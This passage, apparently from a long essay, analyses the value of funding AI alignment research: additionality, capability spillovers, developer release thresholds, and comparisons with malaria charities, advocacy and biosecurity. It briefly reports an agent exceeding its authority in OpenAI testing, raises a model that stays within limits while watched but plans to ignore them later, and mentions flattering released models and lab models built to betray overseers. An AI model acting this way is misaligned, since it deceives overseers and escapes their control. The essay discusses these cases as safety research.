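Critics of grants can cite the second event as evidence for their view. OpenAI found the fault through its own tests and gave up a release that would have earned money. An agent that exceeds its authority is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so in this case OpenAI has a commercial reason to make it safe and will surely spend a great deal to fix it.

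But the attack shows that a company can spend money on a problem and still fail to solve it. One of the richest AI companies in the world lost control of its own test, though it had strong reasons to avoid such an embarrassment. Both events also involved misbehaviour that people could see. If GPT-6.1 Astra had stayed within its limits during testing while planning to ignore them afterwards, it would have passed the same tests. The reply to the critics was about hidden failures like this, and neither event shows whether companies are doing enough about them.

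The investigation of the attack is more direct evidence for grants. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which both started with donors' money. METR began as a project within ARC. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped to lead the investigation, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) cites it as a reason the funder has recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years. No company could have supplied an independent investigator itself, however much it spent, because the investigator's value lies in not working for the company. If Open Philanthropy had decided in 2021 that OpenAI and Anthropic were doing enough alignment research, there might have been no such group for OpenAI to bring in.

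The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese's update of his earlier count, lists about 600 technical safety researchers, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. At the salaries he assumed in 2023, those 85 would cost the companies around $45 million a year. Readers objected that the company counts were too low. McAleese had counted only people who work on safety full time, and he conceded that many others may do so part of the time. Pay has probably risen since 2023 as well, so the real figure could be several times higher, and computing power would add more.

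The companies also give some money to outsiders through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million for 11 projects, about half a percent of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit this year.

### Money or good researchers

For years grantmakers said that they had more money than good projects. In July 2023 John Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* claimed that the shortage had switched from people to money within a month or two. Wentworth relied mostly on word of mouth.

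Open Philanthropy's staff had told another reader that they lacked qualified people to evaluate grants. Someone else pointed out that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar after FTX failed because there was less money in total, which suggests that money was the limit. A third reader noted that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 grants for AI safety, averaging $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging $38,000. Since a small grant takes about as much work to assess as a large one, a funder with few staff will prefer large grants to organisations it knows. On that view, Redwood could get a million dollars more easily than an unknown researcher could get ten thousand.

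Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, confirmed part of this in a later discussion. He said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back their technical work, but that when they looked for opportunities they had missed, they were surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

McAleese proposed testing whether money is scarce by asking if the field would gain more from another talented researcher or from that person's salary, say $100,000. If the salary would help more, money is scarce. The answer depends on which researcher. A training programme in the summer of 2023 accepted about 60 of its 460 applicants and cost less than $1 million, so it was short of neither applicants nor money. McAleese suspected that it was short of experienced people to supervise them. That seems the best explanation of the dispute. Beginners needed money, established groups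 needed senior researchers, and both were waiting for a handful of people to read their applications.

By 2026, money is no longer the main limit for anyone who can convince a large funder. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million. It says that limited staff time is the main thing keeping it from doing more, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, counts 30 to 60 people worldwide who do this job. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million.

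More money may also lower the quality of the research. In the 2023 discussion, one commenter imagined a government putting $100 billion into alignment. People with vaguely related projects would join the field, soon make up nine tenths of it, and judge each other's work by standards unrelated to solving the problem. Cancer research survives this because clinical trials eventually show which drugs work, but alignment has no such trials. Someone replied that machine learning still makes progress despite its enormous size and plentiful public money, because its experiments give quick feedback and its best conferences reject about three quarters of the papers. The first argument is plausible for theoretical alignment research, and the second for experimental work.

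### What grants buy today

The largest grant came in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit that Geoffrey Irving had launched a month earlier. That is more than the whole field's estimated budget for 2023. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation.

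The money pays for computing power, a small budget to fund other groups, and researchers' salaries, which are well above what universities and charities offer but don't include the shares that AI companies give. Resolution won't train large models. It aims to find mathematical and experimental reasons to trust a system before anyone builds it, and says that evidence of why alignment is hard would also be a result. Its plan responds to the objection that companies will do the work anyway. In its launch post, Resolution argues that the AI companies' experiments are unlikely to provide this kind of confidence in time. It acknowledges that all of its bets could fail.

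Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* (2026) reports that Resolution has merged with Timaeus, a smaller non-profit, and is approaching 30 staff. Timaeus's researchers were already working on alignment with other donors' money, so in their case the grant has added only what they can now do better or faster.

The UK-led Alignment Project is instead spreading £27 million over about 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Sixty small teams may never achieve much if progress requires enough good people working closely together. But if nobody knows which approach will work, it is risky to fund one organisation under one leader, even if it pursues several lines of research.

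Resolution wants AI systems to do much of the research. It argues that they can now make real progress on theory, and that theory suits automation because a proof can be checked. If this works, donors' money will go more to computing power than to salaries, and the shortage of researchers will matter less. It would also give companies an advantage, because they have the best models first and far more computing power. Companies are already studying this approach, and Anthropic published its own study of automated alignment researchers in 2026. A donor adds very little by funding automated research that a company could run a few months earlier for less money. It may be better to pay for people who decide what such systems should work on and check whether the results are true.

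Alignment research could receive much more money in future. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers all causes and assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. If 1% of it went to alignment, that would be $400 million a year. Stan points out that the groups investigating AI companies would then depend on those companies' stock market value. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares might still pay for research that embarrasses Anthropic, but it would be better not to rely on that.

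### A range for the additional share

We can now estimate a for a typical grant to researchers outside the companies. It depends on three things: the share of the work that companies would do anyway, including work that the same researchers would do if a company hired them (c); the chance that another donor would have paid (r); and, if so, the share of the money saved that this other donor spends on comparable research (s). Then

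**a = (1 − c) × (1 − r × (1 − s))**

The last term is easy to overlook. If your grant covers something Coefficient Giving would have funded, and Coefficient Giving puts all the money it saves into another good project (s = 100%), you have in effect paid for that project and your grant loses no value. If its staff are too busy to find another project, the money stays unspent until they do. The numbers below are judgments based on the evidence above, not measurements.

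| Period and assumptions | c | r | s | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023, cautious | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 2020–2023, favourable | 10% | 30% | 80% | 0.85 |
| 2026, cautious | 50% | 80% | 30% | 0.22 |
| 2026, favourable | 20% | 50% | 60% | 0.64 |

The additional share of a typical grant was therefore about 0.45 to 0.85 up to 2023 and is about 0.2 to 0.65 now. It fell mostly because of changes among other donors. Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown about sixfold in two years, so a good project is much more likely to find money elsewhere. Coefficient Giving is also short of staff, so when someone else funds a project it would have funded, it is less likely to quickly spend the money it saves on something as good. Companies also compete harder for the same researchers.

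Particular grants can fall far outside these ranges. Money for making current chat models follow instructions better had an additional share below 0.1 in both periods, because companies would have done nearly all of that work anyway. The additional share is high for independent investigation, where c is close to zero, and for grants to capable people whom no large funder has heard of. A small donor who knows such a person may still do better than a billion-dollar foundation that has no time to speak to them.

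## Whether alignment research speeds up AI and adds to the risk

Funding research that nobody else would have done is worthwhile only if the research does more good than harm. Some critics think much alignment research adds more risk (h) than it removes (p × f). If they are right, a high additional share makes a grant for that research worse, because the harm wouldn't have happened without the grant.

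Alignment research could add risk in three ways. It could make AI products more useful and so attract money for building more powerful systems. It could produce ideas that make models more capable. Both would leave less time to prepare for dangerous AI. Alignment research could also persuade developers to release a system they would otherwise have held back.

### ChatGPT and the investment that followed

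Human feedback training is the usual example of the investment route because OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020.

He thought the method added little to companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and developers had other ways to fix obvious faults. He also thought others would have adopted the method anyway as it became more valuable. Holding it back, he argued, would only postpone progress, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly once they realized their mistake. He expected most of the useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so he preferred progress to be slow then rather than earlier.

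But he also saw several benefits, including that researchers can't study how a method fails until someone has built it, and that more ambitious proposals such as debate need the same components. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

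Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, mostly because of human feedback training. Christiano found the $10 billion plausible once Habryka explained that he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, but Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by only one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building general AI.

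They also disagreed about how much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano credited the free, simple interface and the public's ignorance of how good language models had become. He had seen only modest differences between two earlier OpenAI models, one fine-tuned on highly rated answers and the other trained against a reward model. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. He believed, based on someone else's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without a reward model. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

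Neither comparison settles the question, but Christiano's has an important weakness when applied to a public product. Two models can give equally good answers on average, yet a large company may refuse to release one that insults users far more often than the other.

Another critic argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed the method anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that one has to weigh a harm against the benefits. He is right, but an advocate of such work still can't excuse the harm by saying that others would have done the research anyway and then claim the whole benefit.

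### Does a small advance compound?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the London AI start-up Conjecture, objects that small early steps can have large effects later, because progress builds on itself. Conjecture also doubts that competitors find every useful idea quickly. It claims that users of a text game knew for years that models reason better when they write out their steps, before AI companies began training models to do so.

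The argument about compounding is weaker than it sounds. Suppose capability grows exponentially, as C × e^(kt), and a discovery puts the field where it would otherwise have been a week later, so that capability becomes C × e^(k(t + 1 week)). The gap between capability with and without the discovery keeps widening, but every later level of capability, including a dangerous one, arrives exactly one week earlier. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, made this point in reply to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. The same is true of any growth law in which the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached.

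The shift can be smaller than a week if progress also depends on things the discovery doesn't speed up, such as new chips. It can be larger if the discovery attracts investors or competitors who would otherwise have stayed away. Habryka thinks ChatGPT did attract them, so the main dispute is whether it started a race.

Conjecture also wants a much higher standard of evidence for any claim that advancing capabilities helps alignment, because people gain money and prestige from finding such claims convincing. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a company describes product development as safety work, but it doesn't show how large the harm is. Shah added that the alignment researchers he knew felt social pressure in the opposite direction.

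### A hundred dollars for each dollar

In 2021, Cotra proposed that researchers practise alignment on models that know more than their supervisors, and considered whether this would speed up AI. The world was then spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, about 100 times as much as on this kind of alignment work. Each extra dollar spent on the work would therefore have to attract about $100 of investment in AI to speed up AI by the same proportion as alignment. She thought this unlikely, though she admitted that impressive demonstrations attract investors far more than written arguments do.

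ChatGPT shows that such leverage is possible. If human feedback training accounted for half of Habryka's $10 billion, it attracted $5 billion. At 100 to 1, $50 million of alignment work would be an equal proportional increase, and the early research probably cost less than that. However, $5 billion is only 1–2.5% of the total Habryka had in mind. The same percentage of the alignment field's 2023 budget of roughly $130 million is $1.3 million to $3.3 million, and the research probably cost more than that.

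The answer therefore depends on which spending counts as AI investment. Habryka guessed that a dollar spent on applications brings general AI closer by a tenth as much as a dollar spent on building it. The benefit of 1% more alignment research could also be much larger or much smaller than the harm from 1% more AI investment, so equal percentage increases may not cancel out.

### Ideas that make models more capable

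Someone who learns how a model works may also learn how to build a better one. The designers of the language model Mamba tested it on a task based on Anthropic's work on induction heads. They could probably have found another test, but their choice shows how easily ideas pass from interpretability research to model design.

Research that deliberately creates dangerous behaviour on a small scale can also advance AI capabilities. Christiano favours building models in the laboratory that betray their overseers, to study how this happens. One commenter objected that such a model most closely resembles a future dangerous system when its abilities come from the same sources, and that finding those sources advances capabilities.

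The most important ideas behind today's language models came from outside alignment research. Google researchers working on ordinary language tasks invented the transformer, the design that GPT-3 uses, and OpenAI's early work on pre-training had no connection with alignment. Christiano thinks the strongest criticism of people like him is that they helped train large language models at all, not that they worked on human feedback.

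Developments since 2023 make his estimate of a few days less certain. Companies now use reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, often with programs instead of people checking the answers. OpenAI's early work on human feedback required new software for training language models with reinforcement learning. Nobody has shown how much that work sped up the later advances.

### A developer with a threshold

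The third route can add risk even if AI progresses no faster. Suppose a developer will release a system if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2% or less. That threshold is probably too high for everyone else, because the developer keeps the profits but bears only a small part of the damage.

In a hypothetical case, a developer keeps a new system in the laboratory because releasing it would carry a 4% risk. We can assume the system is harmless there. Alignment research then lowers the risk of release to 1.9%, and the developer releases the system. Although the research more than halved the risk of release, the public now faces a 1.9% risk instead of none.

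The result changes if the developer might have released the system without the research. If the chance of that was q, the risk without the research was q × 4%. The research lowers the total risk only if q × 4% is more than 1.9%, so q must be above 47.5%.

| Situation | Risk without the research | Risk with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer would have released the system anyway | 4% | 1.9% | −2.1 |
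| There was an even chance of release | 2% | 1.9% | −0.1 |
| The developer would never have released it | 0% | 1.9% | +1.9 |
| As above, but the research hides most of the fault, and the true risk falls only to 3.5% | 0% | 3.5% | +3.5 |
| The developer wrongly believed the risk was 1.5%, and the research reveals that it is 4% | 4% | 0% | −4.0 |

Society can be better off despite a higher risk, since a release may also bring new medicines or cheaper goods. If those benefits justify a risk of up to 0.5%, releasing the system at 1.9% is a mistake, but releasing it at 0.3% is worthwhile. Research therefore does harm if it brings the risk only just under the developer's threshold, but does good if it brings the risk below 0.5%.

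The developer may also respond to safer methods by building a more powerful system, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. If it keeps doing so until the risk is back at 2%, the research has made AI more capable without making anyone safer.

Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) extends this argument to problems that developers can't see. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments understand it well enough to hold back a system until someone solves it. Solving a legible problem removes their reason to wait, so developers release the system with any illegible problems unsolved. Dai therefore thinks that making illegible problems legible is more important than solving either kind.

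His argument depends on developers waiting to release dangerous systems until they have made them safer. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, does require adequate safeguards before the company releases a system with certain dangerous abilities. But in 2025 OpenAI also released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, when flattery was already a well-known problem. Readers who doubt that companies will hold back dangerous systems have less reason to worry that research will persuade them to release those systems.

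### Safety scores that rise with ability

A donor who wants to avoid funding capability research needs a way to recognise it. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined one obvious source of evidence, scores on safety benchmarks. They combined the results of dozens of language models on standard tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge into a single capability score for each model. They then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on each safety benchmark.

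More capable models tended to score better on many safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness, knowledge of ethics and alignment with human preferences. These included TruthfulQA, although larger models had generally done worse on it in 2021. Capability had little to do with scores for bias or for some kinds of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). More capable models also tended to be more prone to flattery and to have more knowledge useful for making weapons.

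Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. They recommended benchmarks that measure something other than capability. Suppose models with a capability score of 60 average 50 points on an honesty test, and models with a capability score of 80 average 65. A method that raises a model's honesty score from 50 to 65 while its capability score stays at 60 has made the model more honest. If the capability score also rises to 80, the method has improved honesty no more than the gain in capability would have on its own.

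The study can't show that safety research causes AI to advance, because it compares finished models rather than the effects of particular methods. A method could attract billions in investment without changing any benchmark score. In 2025, Ren and others released MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so researchers can measure a part of safety that doesn't improve with size.

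Funders can also choose projects that improve safety more relative to how much they speed up AI. Christiano favours research on rare but very harmful failures, on tasks whose results people can't easily judge, and on models that seem to have information they don't give their users. Cotra's rule against training larger models serves the same purpose. Theoretical work often has little use in current products, so it is less likely to attract investment, though it is also harder to check.

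Avoiding every topic with commercial uses would exclude much of the most relevant research, because companies also want honest and reliable models. But a rule that accepts any project that helps alignment more than capabilities is too lenient. Some alignment problems may need decades of work in which each step depends on the last, so adding researchers can't make up for lost years. A project could advance alignment more than capabilities and still leave too little time to finish that work.

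### When the added risk is larger

We can put the routes together in one expression for the added risk:

**h = t × r + d**

Here t is how many years sooner dangerous AI arrives because of the research, r is how much risk an extra year of preparation would remove, and d is the risk from releases the research made possible.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10%, a line of research removes 1% of that risk (0.1 percentage points), and an extra year before dangerous AI arrives would lower it by one percentage point. If we ignore d, the research does harm once it brings dangerous AI forward by more than 0.1 years, or about five weeks. Christiano's estimate for his own work, a few days, is well below this. If half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks was due to human feedback, that gives four to eight weeks, a range that includes the five-week threshold. With these numbers, their disagreement about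 timing is large enough to change whether the research was worth doing.

The releases could matter more. If the same research has a 1 in 20 chance of persuading a developer to release the system with a 1.9% risk, and nobody would otherwise have released it, d is 0.095 percentage points. That cancels nearly all of the benefit, even before counting any effect on timing.

An alignment method is therefore most likely to add more risk than it removes when it fixes faults that customers notice but leaves hidden ones in place. Such a method has a small f, attracts investment, and removes the developer's most obvious reason to delay a release. Research that finds hidden faults gives the developer a reason to wait, provided that someone with the power to stop a release believes the results.

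## Alignment research compared with other uses of the same money

Even if alignment research lowers the risk, adds to what companies do and causes little harm, a donor might do more good by giving the money to something else. To check the fifth premise, the donor needs to know what else the same money would buy.

### A government's test and a donor's

American agencies value each death avoided at about $10 million, so by their measure a programme that saves lives at $1 million each has benefits worth ten times its cost. It would still be a poor choice for a donor, because some charities save lives for far less. GiveWell, an American organisation, searches for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. According to its *Our Top Charities*, saving a life in 2022–2024 cost an average of $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 with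 payments to Nigerian families who bring their babies for vaccination, and $5,500 with mosquito nets.

More recent totals fit these figures. In the year to January 2026, GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save 86,000 lives, or one for every $4,965. The true cost per life is somewhat lower, because GiveWell counted lives only for grants whose main aim was to reduce deaths.

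In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) recommended Jones's paper on AI spending to other donors. A reader pointed out that a price of $5,000 is 2,000 times lower than $10 million. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who count American lives, and wasn't trying to rank causes.

If Shulman and Thornley's package against global catastrophes costs $400 billion and lowers the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. It passes the American test but costs 16 times as much per life saved as GiveWell's charities.

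Large donors already demand much more than break-even. *Giving Tuesday*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), quotes Coefficient Giving's statement that its global health and wellbeing grants must produce 1,000 units of benefit, in its own dollar-like measure, for each dollar spent. By that rule, it would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of getting an American shipping law repealed ten years early. A funder can therefore require very high returns and still fund work that will probably fail.

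### What a $100 million grant has to achieve

At $5,000 per life, $100 million saves 20,000 lives. Suppose that a donor considers giving it to alignment research instead, and that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 5%, the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, half of the research would not have happened without the grant, and the research adds no risk. The share of the risk that the research has to remove, f, follows in three steps:

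1. A 5% chance of 8 billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths.
2. Only half of the research counts, so removing the entire risk would earn the grant credit for 200 million lives.
3. To earn credit for 20,000 lives, the research must remove 20,000 / 200 million, or **one ten-thousandth of the risk**.

In absolute terms, the grant needs a one-in-400,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, $100 million provides only a one-in-a-million chance. A donor who accepts their rate and cares only about people alive now would do better to buy mosquito nets.

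The comparison treats all lives as equal. GiveWell's charities mostly save small children, who have more years ahead than the average person, so a donor who counts years of life would require a somewhat larger f. A catastrophe that ended human control without killing everyone would involve fewer deaths, though many people would consider it nearly as bad as extinction.

### A guess that gives $73 per life

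To get a cost per life, the donor needs an actual value for f. Suppose the world has already spent $1 billion on alignment research, and each doubling of that stock removes 5% of the risk. Adding $100 million increases the stock by a tenth, which is 0.1375 of a doubling, so

f ≈ 0.1375 × 5% = 0.69%

and the grant saves 200 million × 0.69%, or about 1.4 million lives. The cost is about **$73 per life**, nearly 70 times cheaper than GiveWell's charities.

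The table varies the assumptions. Its middle column gives the share of the risk that research must remove to match $5,000 per life saved. This share is not an estimate of how well research works.

| Assumption changed | Share of the risk to remove | Cost per life with the guess about doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | $73 |
| Risk of 1% | 0.05% | $364 |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0.5% | $3,600 |
| The catastrophe kills 1 billion people | 0.08% | $582 |
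| A fifth of the research is additional | 0.025% | $182 |
| The research adds half as much risk as it removes | 0.02% | $145 |
| The world has already spent $3 billion | 0.01% | $211 |
| Each doubling removes 0.5% of the risk | 0.01% | $727 |
| Each doubling removes 0.05% of the risk | 0.01% | $7,300 |
| Risk of 1%, a fifth additional, $3 billion spent, 0.5% per doubling | 0.125% | $26,000 |

Dividing the effect of a doubling by 100 is the only single change in the table that puts alignment research behind the charities. Alignment research falls behind once the effect drops below about 0.07% per doubling. But the four changes combined in the last row, none of which is extreme or enough by itself, raise its cost to five times that of the charities. The stock of $1 billion is also probably too low for 2026, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit that much to technical safety, security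 and training this year.

The ranking could also reverse if the research adds risk, for example by speeding up the arrival of dangerous AI. In the main case, the research lowers the risk by 0.034 percentage points. If an extra year of preparation lowers the risk by one percentage point, bringing dangerous AI forward by 12 or 13 days would cancel that gain.

The $73 figure depends on a guess about doublings, and nobody has measurements to support it. A sceptic who assumes 0.05% instead of 5% has no less evidence than the advocate. Malaria nets have been tested in many trials, but GiveWell (2017) still considers a group's track record and the strength of the evidence separately from cost-effectiveness estimates, because those estimates have many limitations.

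An advocate can reply that the guess only needs some chance of being right. If that chance is one in ten, and otherwise the research does nothing, the expected cost is $730 per life. The ranking changes only if the chance is below about one in 69. This is a good reply to someone who demands proof, but a donor who compares many causes by rough guesses and picks the one with the best result will tend to pick the one with the most generous guess. Few of the projects that people can imagine saving 70 times as many lives per dollar as mosquito nets would actually do so.

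### Earlier estimates

Others have also estimated the cost-effectiveness of alignment research, usually per researcher. A discussion titled *Quant Model for AI Safety Donations* uses the example of a researcher who costs $1 million and lowers existential risk by one in a million. With 8 billion people at stake, that is $125 per life. The Oxford Prioritisation Project, which compared causes for donors, assumed that a researcher's whole career at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute costs $1.8 million, with a range of $1 million to $3 million. At that cost, the same reduction in risk would come to $225 per life. The project's own estimate put AI safety ahead of work on global poverty, even when it counted only the present generation.

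People disagree more about what researchers achieve than about what they cost. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours implicitly used $100,000 per worker per year, while organisations in a 2018 survey valued a senior hire at an average of $3 million over three years, ten times as much per year. The one-in-a-million effect was an illustration, and nobody could say whether the true effect was ten or a thousand times smaller.

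Rethink Priorities, a research group, later built a software tool for comparing causes that accounts for the chance that a project fails or backfires. Its placeholder values gave a very large alignment project a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If we apply that to the $100 million grant, the research must remove 0.37% of the risk in the 2.7% of cases where it has an effect, assuming it never does harm. Users who ran the tool with its default values found that campaigns to improve the lives of farmed chickens did better per dollar than projects on AI risk. That result depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts and on placeholder values for the AI projects, so it is only weak evidence that the chicken campaigns are a better use of money, but it does show that malaria charities aren't the only alternative worth comparing with alignment research.

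The tool also lets donors give bad outcomes extra weight. Under most of those settings, a project that might increase the risk of extinction looked worse than doing nothing, even though its average effect was good. The break-even calculation above does not account for this because it uses only averages.

### Paying for policy or for delay

Many people who take AI catastrophe seriously would not fund alignment research. Michael Dickens, a donor, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* that alignment research may well not solve the problem before superintelligent AI arrives.

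Dickens also thinks research gets too much of the money. In *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, a report for Rethink Priorities, he argues that technical and policy research reduce risk only when governments and companies adopt the results. He roughly estimates that work on getting them adopted receives less than a tenth as much money as research does. The flattering chat model that OpenAI released in 2025 supports his view.

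In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens puts the probability of doom at around 50%, doubts that a pause, milder regulation or alignment research will work, and calls advocacy for a pause the least bad option. "I don't have a strong argument for why I believe this," he adds. He found good evidence that nationwide protests have an effect, but no good evidence that small protests like those he was funding do. He prefers a pause partly because it would also allow time to deal with dangers that alignment doesn't address, such as criminals using an obedient AI.

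We can use the same formula to compare research with advocacy for a delay. On the guess about doublings, the $100 million research grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.017 percentage points, or 0.0017 points for each $10 million. If a one-year delay lowers the probability by one point, $10 million of advocacy matches the research if it raises the chance of such a delay by 0.17 percentage points. It matches GiveWell's charities if it raises the chance by only one in 40,000. It isn't absurd to expect this of a good campaign, but nobody has measured it, and a bad campaign could divide voters along party lines and make a delay less likely.

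Knight Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* argues for funding alignment research over pausing AI, because a delay is useful only if something else progresses in the meantime. If the Earth had formed 1,000 years later, AI would also arrive 1,000 years later, and nobody would be any safer. Lee estimates that the world spends $0.1–0.2 billion a year on alignment and $200–600 billion on making AI more capable. Adding $1 billion to each would multiply alignment funding at least fivefold and raise capability funding by half a percent at most. Lee therefore expects more money for alignment to help about as much as a large cut in capability spending.

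This makes sense if money can advance alignment research as easily as a pause can give it more time, which is doubtful for research that more people can't speed up. The amounts are also out of date, because Coefficient Giving's commitments have already taken the field through the first few doublings. When commenters asked what the extra money would buy, Lee gave only a vague list, which included better security at AI companies, university grants and a reserve for emergencies.

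Lee also argues that a country that spends 8,000 times as much on its military as on alignment must believe that the military risk is 8,000 times as large. Critics replied that this doesn't follow, because spending should depend on how much the next dollar achieves. Lee answered that a country whose enemies were building swarms of drones that nobody could stop would surely keep paying for research into defences, even if every idea had failed so far. Lee is right that a country shouldn't spend nothing just because it doesn't know what to fund, but that uncertainty is a good reason to start with less. The example also gives no reason to prefer alignment to another cause with better plans.

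Dickens's argument from neglect has the same gap. Advocacy may receive a tenth as much money as research, but this makes it ten times as effective only if the two respond to money equally well.

Slowing AI could even be harmful. An older analysis on the GiveWell blog used a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. On a simple reading of the answers, faster AI progress could easily lower humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks. However, the result was very sensitive to numbers that nobody could estimate well, and other values reversed it. This is a weak argument for speeding up AI, but a donor who funds delay should subtract something from its estimated benefit to account for the other dangers people face in the meantime.

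Some grantmakers who expect disaster by default support technical research as well as advocacy. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* favours technical work ambitious enough to apply to superintelligence, along with projects that delay unaligned superintelligence. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, most values groups that influence the policies of governments and AI companies, but he also values unorthodox technical research. He advises donors to use what they know about particular people, because large funders have probably already paid for the projects that look good to everyone. This advice would apply to both advocacy and research.

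### Pandemics

If we put Toby Ord's 3% risk estimate for engineered pandemics into the calculation above, $100 million for biosecurity has to remove 0.017% of the risk to match GiveWell's charities, compared with 0.01% for alignment research if the risk from AI is 5%. This difference is too small to show which is the better use of the money.

Biosecurity has other advantages. It also helps against ordinary pandemics, as Shulman and Thornley pointed out, and donors can find out whether a mask or a pathogen detector works because researchers can test it.

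Some biosecurity spending also protects people from anyone who uses an obedient AI to make a weapon. Researchers have shown that an AI system built to design medicines can propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, and similar methods might work for pathogens. Alignment research would not necessarily help against a malicious user, but a vaccine would help against a pathogen they released. A donor who expects AI to kill people mainly by helping terrorists should probably favour biosecurity. A donor who fears that AI systems will take over by themselves has more reason to fund alignment, because such a system could find weapons that biosecurity does not protect against.

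### Present-day harms and the charge of distraction

AI already harms people through biased decisions, misinformation and invasions of privacy, and researchers can often tell whether a remedy worked. It is harder to compare the value of a remedy with that of saving lives. Suppose a $1 million project saves 2,000 people from wrongly losing their welfare payments. GiveWell's charities would save 200 lives with that money, so the project is better only if sparing ten people this experience is worth more than saving one life. Some donors will think it is, for example because losing the payments would make people homeless. Others will fund such projects for reasons of justice, which this comparison leaves out.

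Critics often make a stronger claim, that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from these harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* said so, and David Thorstad, who questioned the value of reducing existential risk, has argued that companies use the subject to look responsible while they avoid pressure over the damage they already do. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from such sources. On their version, talk about existential risk has four effects:

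- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy and argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.

If it does all this, the argument goes, it must distract from harms that AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of these effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a better explanation for this than talk of extinction. Executives in other industries were also powerful, and they usually played down the dangers of their products. Google withdrew an image generator in 2024 because of faults that users could see, which suggests it was not trying to limit discussion to the future. California's governor signed several laws on current problems such as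 deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks.

They also deny that attention to one danger must reduce attention to another, citing evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while existential risk was in the news. They concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing offensive material from training data may reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

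Their case against the argument is convincing about public debate, though most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and one author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. It is less useful to a donor, who can spend each dollar only once, whereas newspapers can cover bias and extinction in the same week. Whether an alignment grant takes money from work on present harms, such as biased software, depends on what the donor would have funded instead. If the donor would have bought mosquito nets, the grant takes no money from that work.

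### If people are the real danger

Another objection is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or gullible. On this view, they build systems without thinking ahead, believe the advertising, and give machines poorly considered orders. There are good reasons to correct these faults anyway, so these critics see little need to spend money on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

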